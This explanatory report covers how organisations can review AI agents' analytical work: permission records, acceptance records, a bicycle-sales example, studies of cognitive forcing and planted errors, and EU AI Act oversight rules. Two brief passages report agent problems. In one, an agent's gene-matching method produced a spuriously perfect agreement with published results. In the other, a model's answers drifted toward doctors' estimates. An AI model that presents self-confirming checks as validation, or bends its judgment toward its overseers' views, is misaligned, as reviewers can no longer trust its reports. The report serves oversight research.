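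Reviewers therefore need some view of the process, even though a flowchart did poorly in the comparison of summaries. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an interactive diagram of an agent's completed steps on 20 people who regularly use agents. People understood the work better and found more errors with the diagram than with only the prompt. Some of the errors were difficult or impossible to find from the final output. Checking succeeded mainly when people compared several sources of evidence.

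The two results are compatible because the studies compared different things. In one study, the 20 users had either a diagram or much less information about the process. In the other, the people who did poorly with a flowchart could always open the full trace, and the alternatives to the flowchart were other summaries of the same work. A diagram can be better than nothing and still encourage people to approve of the steps without testing them.

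Reviewers outside the team that ran an agent often lack the material to check its work. Ding and colleagues examined 24 research systems and found that 83 per cent had released their code, but only 38 per cent had released the traces or random seeds needed to reproduce a run. A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices so that someone else can repeat them. A reviewer with only the code can see what a program was written to do, but may not be able to tell what happened when it ran, such as how many patients a hospital script dropped.

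## How to separate permission to run from acceptance of the result

Someone who inherits an agent's analysis needs to know which parts a person has checked, but can't learn this from a log of approved actions. An organisation can solve this by recording one decision before the run about what the agent may do, and another afterwards about whether to accept the result. Whoever makes the second decision does not count the earlier permission as evidence that the result is right.

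This process is a reasoned proposal. Researchers have suggested or tested some of its parts, but nobody appears to have tested the whole.

### Permission to run

A permission should list what the agent may read, change and spend, and what it must not do. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft written for banks, suggests a format. It sorts actions into twelve classes, from reading data to moving money and creating further agents, and lists the actions each agent may and may not take. In one example, an agent that investigates possible money laundering may read transactions and recommend how to handle a case, but may not close the case or contact the customer. The assurance behind these limits expires after a month, or sooner if the model, its tools or its controls change materially.

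Whoever is responsible for the data and systems doesn't need to know any statistics to give an agent permission to run. Hsu and colleagues also propose a certificate for the platforms on which banks build agents. They state that it covers only containment and "says nothing about whether any particular agent's work is good".

### Acceptance of the result

The second record has an entry for each of the four places where an analysis can go wrong:

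| What to judge | Evidence needed | Who can judge it | Entry if nobody has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included data | Sources, number of records before and after each exclusion, and a total from elsewhere | Someone who knows how the organisation collects the data | "Not checked: whether any records are missing" |
| Method | Code, assumptions, and results from other reasonable methods | Someone who could have done the analysis | "Not checked: whether the method suits the question" |
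| Execution | Log, output, and a second run on the same data | Anyone able to run the code | "Not checked: whether the reported figures match the output" |
| Wording of the conclusion | The draft conclusion next to the output | Someone who knows both the subject and the method | "Not checked: whether the results support this claim" |

If nobody has checked a result, its entry should say "not checked", because a later reader could mistake a blank for a pass. The entry should also name who could do the check and say which uses of the result should wait until then.

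Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, propose a similar record for accountants. In an invented example, loans worth 1,000,000 have a 3 per cent chance of default, and the lender would lose 40 per cent of the money if they did. The expected loss is

1,000,000 × 0.03 × 0.40 = 12,000.

The record lists the 12,000 as a finished calculation but contains no conclusion about how much the lender should set aside. For example, nobody has yet established whether the economic scenarios behind the figures are adequate. Huang and colleagues have not tested the record with accountants.

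### A sales forecast and its review record

Suppose a chain of 12 bicycle shops asks an agent to forecast sales for March to May so that it can order stock. It sold 10,000 bicycles in those months last year. The head of IT records this permission:

*May read the sales database, write to one folder and spend $20 on computing. May not open customer records, change the database, send anything outside the company or place orders. Expires tonight.*

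The agent reports that "spring sales will grow 12 per cent, to 11,200". The company then fills in the review record:

| Item | Evidence seen | Judged by | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included data | Monthly totals for all 12 shops, compared with the accounts | Finance manager | Accepted. The totals match. |
| Method | Forecasts from last year's growth (11,200), three years' average growth (10,400), and last year's sales without a spring discount (9,900) | Sales analyst | Accepted as a range. All three methods are defensible. |
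| Discount | None | Nobody | Not checked: whether the discount will return. The head of marketing decides in January. |
| Execution | Log and a second run | Sales analyst | Accepted. The second run also gave 11,200. |
| Wording | Draft conclusion and all three forecasts | Sales analyst and finance manager | Changed to "between 9,900 and 11,200, depending mainly on the discount". |
| **Decision** | | Finance manager | **Accepted for an order of 9,900. Withheld for the other 1,300.** |

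The finance manager could confirm that the data were complete but might not have known whether one year's growth was a sound basis for a forecast. The analyst knew whether it was, but could not know what marketing would decide. The head of IT's permission is not in the review because it has no bearing on the forecast.

A full review like this would be excessive for a chart that nobody will act on, but adding the line "not checked" would take almost no effort.

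### Which measures researchers have tested

A form does not make anyone better at finding errors. Several measures might, but researchers have tested few of them with agents:

| Measure | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Tested with AI advice, but not with agents' analyses |
| Looking for assumptions in the AI's plan | Tested with a language model's plans and drafts |
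| Human checkpoints on the question, method and publication | Tested with agents in one set of experiments |
| Reanalysis with other defensible choices | Agents have done it, but its value to reviewers is a reasoned proposal |
| Comparison with a known result | Used with an agent in one case, without a comparison group |
| Planted errors as a routine test of reviewers | Used in research on agents, but a reasoned proposal for organisations |

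### Judging before seeing the answer

The sales analyst could write down her own forecast before opening the agent's. If she wrote 10,300, the gap of 900 would give her a reason to look for the cause.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea with 199 people. For each pictured meal, participants chose an ingredient to replace and a substitute that would cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions and was wrong a quarter of the time. Some designs showed its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others, called cognitive forcing designs, pushed people to think for themselves by making them answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click to see the suggestion.

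When the AI chose the wrong ingredient to remove, people followed it 64 per cent of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately, and 48 per cent of the time with cognitive forcing. Forcing raised the share of correct choices on these meals from 8 to 27 per cent, but people with no AI got 49 per cent right. When the researchers counted both choices together, forcing reduced overreliance only from 30 to 26 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

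Cognitive forcing also seems to have made people reject more good advice. Across all meals, they removed the right ingredient 56 per cent of the time without forcing and 57 per cent with it. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, we can estimate how often people chose correctly when the AI was right:

without forcing: (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) / 0.75 = 72%

with forcing: (0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) / 0.75 = 67%.

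This is approximate because the published averages are adjusted. People also found the forcing designs more complex. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people answer first over making them wait 30 seconds.

In a newer trial, reported in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 doctors diagnosed written cases with a version of the language model GPT-4. Those who answered before seeing the AI's opinion scored 82 per cent on average, and those who could use it from the start scored 85 per cent. The difference could be due to chance (the 95 per cent confidence interval for the second group's advantage was −1.7 to 7.6 points). On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the second group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points.

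Doctors who answered first took an average of 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 seconds for the other group. That difference was not significant either, but it grew to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions.

The AI scored 87 per cent alone, so following it was usually a good strategy. The scores do not show how often doctors accepted its mistakes, which answering first is meant to prevent. The researchers also saw signs that the AI's answers shifted towards the doctors' when it received them with the case, even though it was told to analyse the case independently. A reviewer who wants a second opinion should therefore not show the agent her estimate until it has finished.

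Huang and colleagues also recommend an early estimate, but warn that people may cling to a wrong one. In many analyses, the reviewer cannot guess the answer. The hospital researcher could not have estimated the effect of a new drug, but she could have written down that the analysis should include 200 patients. A report based on 180 would then have stood out.

### Questioning the plan

Reviewers can also identify a plan's assumptions. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people a language model's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before judging the draft, some people had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither.

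People who looked for assumptions accepted significantly fewer errors than people who considered changed steps, but neither group differed significantly from people who had no questions to answer. The groups did not differ significantly in workload or in how often they rejected correct drafts. People rated the questions about changed steps as more helpful, although those questions went with the most accepted errors.

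The paper's adjusted analysis ranks the four groups on accuracy in the opposite order from the raw results. In that analysis, people were also more accurate on the tasks with errors, though they were less accurate on them in the raw results. The simplest explanation is that the analysis counted inaccurate answers as accurate. If so, the group that looked for assumptions did significantly better than the group with no questions, but the paper doesn't settle this.

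### Human checkpoints in agents' research

*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* reports the most direct test with agents. The agents carried out whole research projects on four datasets. In one version, fixed code handled the data and calculations, and a person had to approve the research question, the method and publication. Sixteen of these 100 projects failed, compared with 72 of 100 when agents wrote all the code and nobody intervened.

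A further 80 projects separated the effect of fixed code from that of human checkpoints. Checkpoints were associated with a fall in the failure rate from 35 to 20 per cent in projects with fixed code, and from 70 to 45 per cent in projects without it. Overall, 21 of 40 projects failed without checkpoints and 13 of 40 failed with them. That is a 20-point improvement, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1 point worse to 41 points better.

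The researchers counted it as a success when a person refused to publish a flawed project. Expert reviewers found the method not credible in 35 of the 100 main projects with checkpoints, yet only 16 counted as failures, presumably because people stopped many of the others. The failure rate does not show whether people also blocked sound work.

### Trying other defensible analyses

Sensible methods gave different answers in the three bicycle forecasts, as they did in the forking-paths study, so a reviewer should ask for more than one analysis.

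An agent can run alternatives with little effort, but someone still has to decide which ones are defensible. The reviewer should choose them before seeing their results and report every result, including those that disagree with the original. No experiment appears to have tested whether seeing this range of results helps people judge an agent's original one.

### Comparing with a known result

Nekrutenko, Callan and colleagues (2025), in *Standardizing RNA-seq Analysis of Fungal Pathogens Using BRC-Analytics and Agentic AI*, used an agent to help repeat the analyses in two published studies of a drug-resistant fungus, *Candidozyma auris*. The studies used RNA sequencing, which measures how active each gene is, to find genes whose activity differs between strains. The published results used older gene names, so the researchers had to match these with the current names before comparing the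 results.

The agent first suggested matching each published gene with whichever gene in the new analysis showed the most similar change in activity. The two sets of results then agreed almost perfectly (R² = 0.9996, where 1 means the points lie exactly on a line), but only 2 of the 203 matches were correct.

The agent's method guaranteed this agreement because it paired genes whose changes were close in value. If one gene had a published change of −2.00 and an unrelated gene in the new analysis had a change of −2.01, the method would pair them, and their closeness would then look like evidence that the new analysis had reproduced the old one.

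The researchers found the mistake by checking the matches against the official list of old and new names from NCBI, a US government database. They also confirmed that each pair of genes matched on the list coded for an identical protein. With the right names, the comparison of 203 genes had an R² of 0.94, lower than the meaningless figure. Across all four comparisons with the published studies, R² ranged from 0.89 to 0.9998, and at least 97 per cent of genes changed in the same direction. *SCF1*, the gene at the centre of one study, again showed the largest fall in activity.

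A known result is a useful check on the agent's work only if the agent's method could have produced a different one. Even then, a match does not prove that the original study was right, because the new analysis used the same raw data and any fault in the experiment would affect both.

When a question is new, a reviewer can test the method on a case whose answer she already knows. The bicycle company could give the agent only the data available before last March and ask it to forecast last spring's sales. If it predicted 9,100 instead of the actual 10,000, the company would know the method's forecast was 9 per cent too low.

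### Testing whether reviewers add anything

Hsu and colleagues propose that banks measure how long people take to approve an agent's actions, how often they edit or reject them, and how many planted mistakes they catch. To plant a mistake, the system would occasionally show a reviewer a wrong action and block it before it could take effect. If a bank's records show that people approve by reflex, the bank would have to treat the agent as working largely on its own, even if its settings require approval.

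Their proposal is about actions, but an organisation could use the same measures for finished results:

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Decision time | Decisions too quick for anyone to have read the work | Whether someone who took longer was checking it |
| Edit rate | Whether reviewers change anything | Whether their changes correct errors |
| Rejection rate | Whether reviewers ever refuse a result | Whether they refuse the wrong ones |
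| Planted mistakes caught | How many known errors reviewers find | How well they find other kinds of error |

Like a high approval rate, a high rejection rate doesn't show whether people are reviewing carefully. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), AI advice was right 75 per cent of the time, and people overrode it in 30.5 per cent of trials. About two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. People overrode 28 per cent of the correct advice and 39 per cent of the wrong advice, so they were only slightly better than chance at telling the two apart.

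Edits have a similar problem. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, measured how closely 47 people's writing matched an AI's suggestions. Every suggestion was accurate, so a close match did not mean that anyone had accepted an error. Likewise, a reviewer who rewrites half of a correct report has a high edit rate but may not have improved the report.

Planting mistakes can reveal a weakness that these records would miss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced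 radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

An organisation should mix planted errors with correct work, as researchers do, and compare which errors its reviewers and its automatic checks catch. Suppose it plants 40 errors, and the automatic checks catch 24 and the reviewers catch 20. If the automatic checks also catch 16 of the reviewers' 20, the reviewers find only four that the checks miss.

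Now suppose the agent produces 1,000 real results, of which 50 are wrong, and the automatic checks and reviewers perform at the same rates as before. The checks catch 30 of the errors, and reviewers catch another five. If the checks raise no false alarms, reviewers have 970 results to read. At 15 minutes each, they spend nearly 50 hours for every extra error they catch. That might be worthwhile for medical research but not for routine sales charts.

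Small tests cannot reliably rank individual reviewers. Someone who catches 12 of 20 planted errors could have a true detection rate from about 39 to 78 per cent. Hsu and colleagues call for protections against using such tests to punish staff. They also acknowledge that nobody has established which decision times or detection rates are good enough, or whether catching planted errors predicts how people handle unusual real ones.

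### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring and credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible for oversight must be able to interpret the output, disregard it when necessary, and remain aware of automation bias, which Article 14 describes as a possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much.

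Awareness alone may achieve little, since the non-programmers in Virk and Liu's study missed serious flaws despite a warning on every task. Article 14 does not set a share of errors that reviewers must catch or require a separate record of what they checked. It is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

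These duties do not apply yet. The EU planned to introduce most of them in August 2026, but the European Parliament adopted changes to the Act in June. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) says the changes mainly bought more time. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the human oversight duties are unchanged but now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring. The remaining high-risk systems follow in August 2028. The European Parliament's guide *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) also gives 2028 as the year the law takes full effect. An ordinary sales forecast would normally fall outside the high-risk rules.
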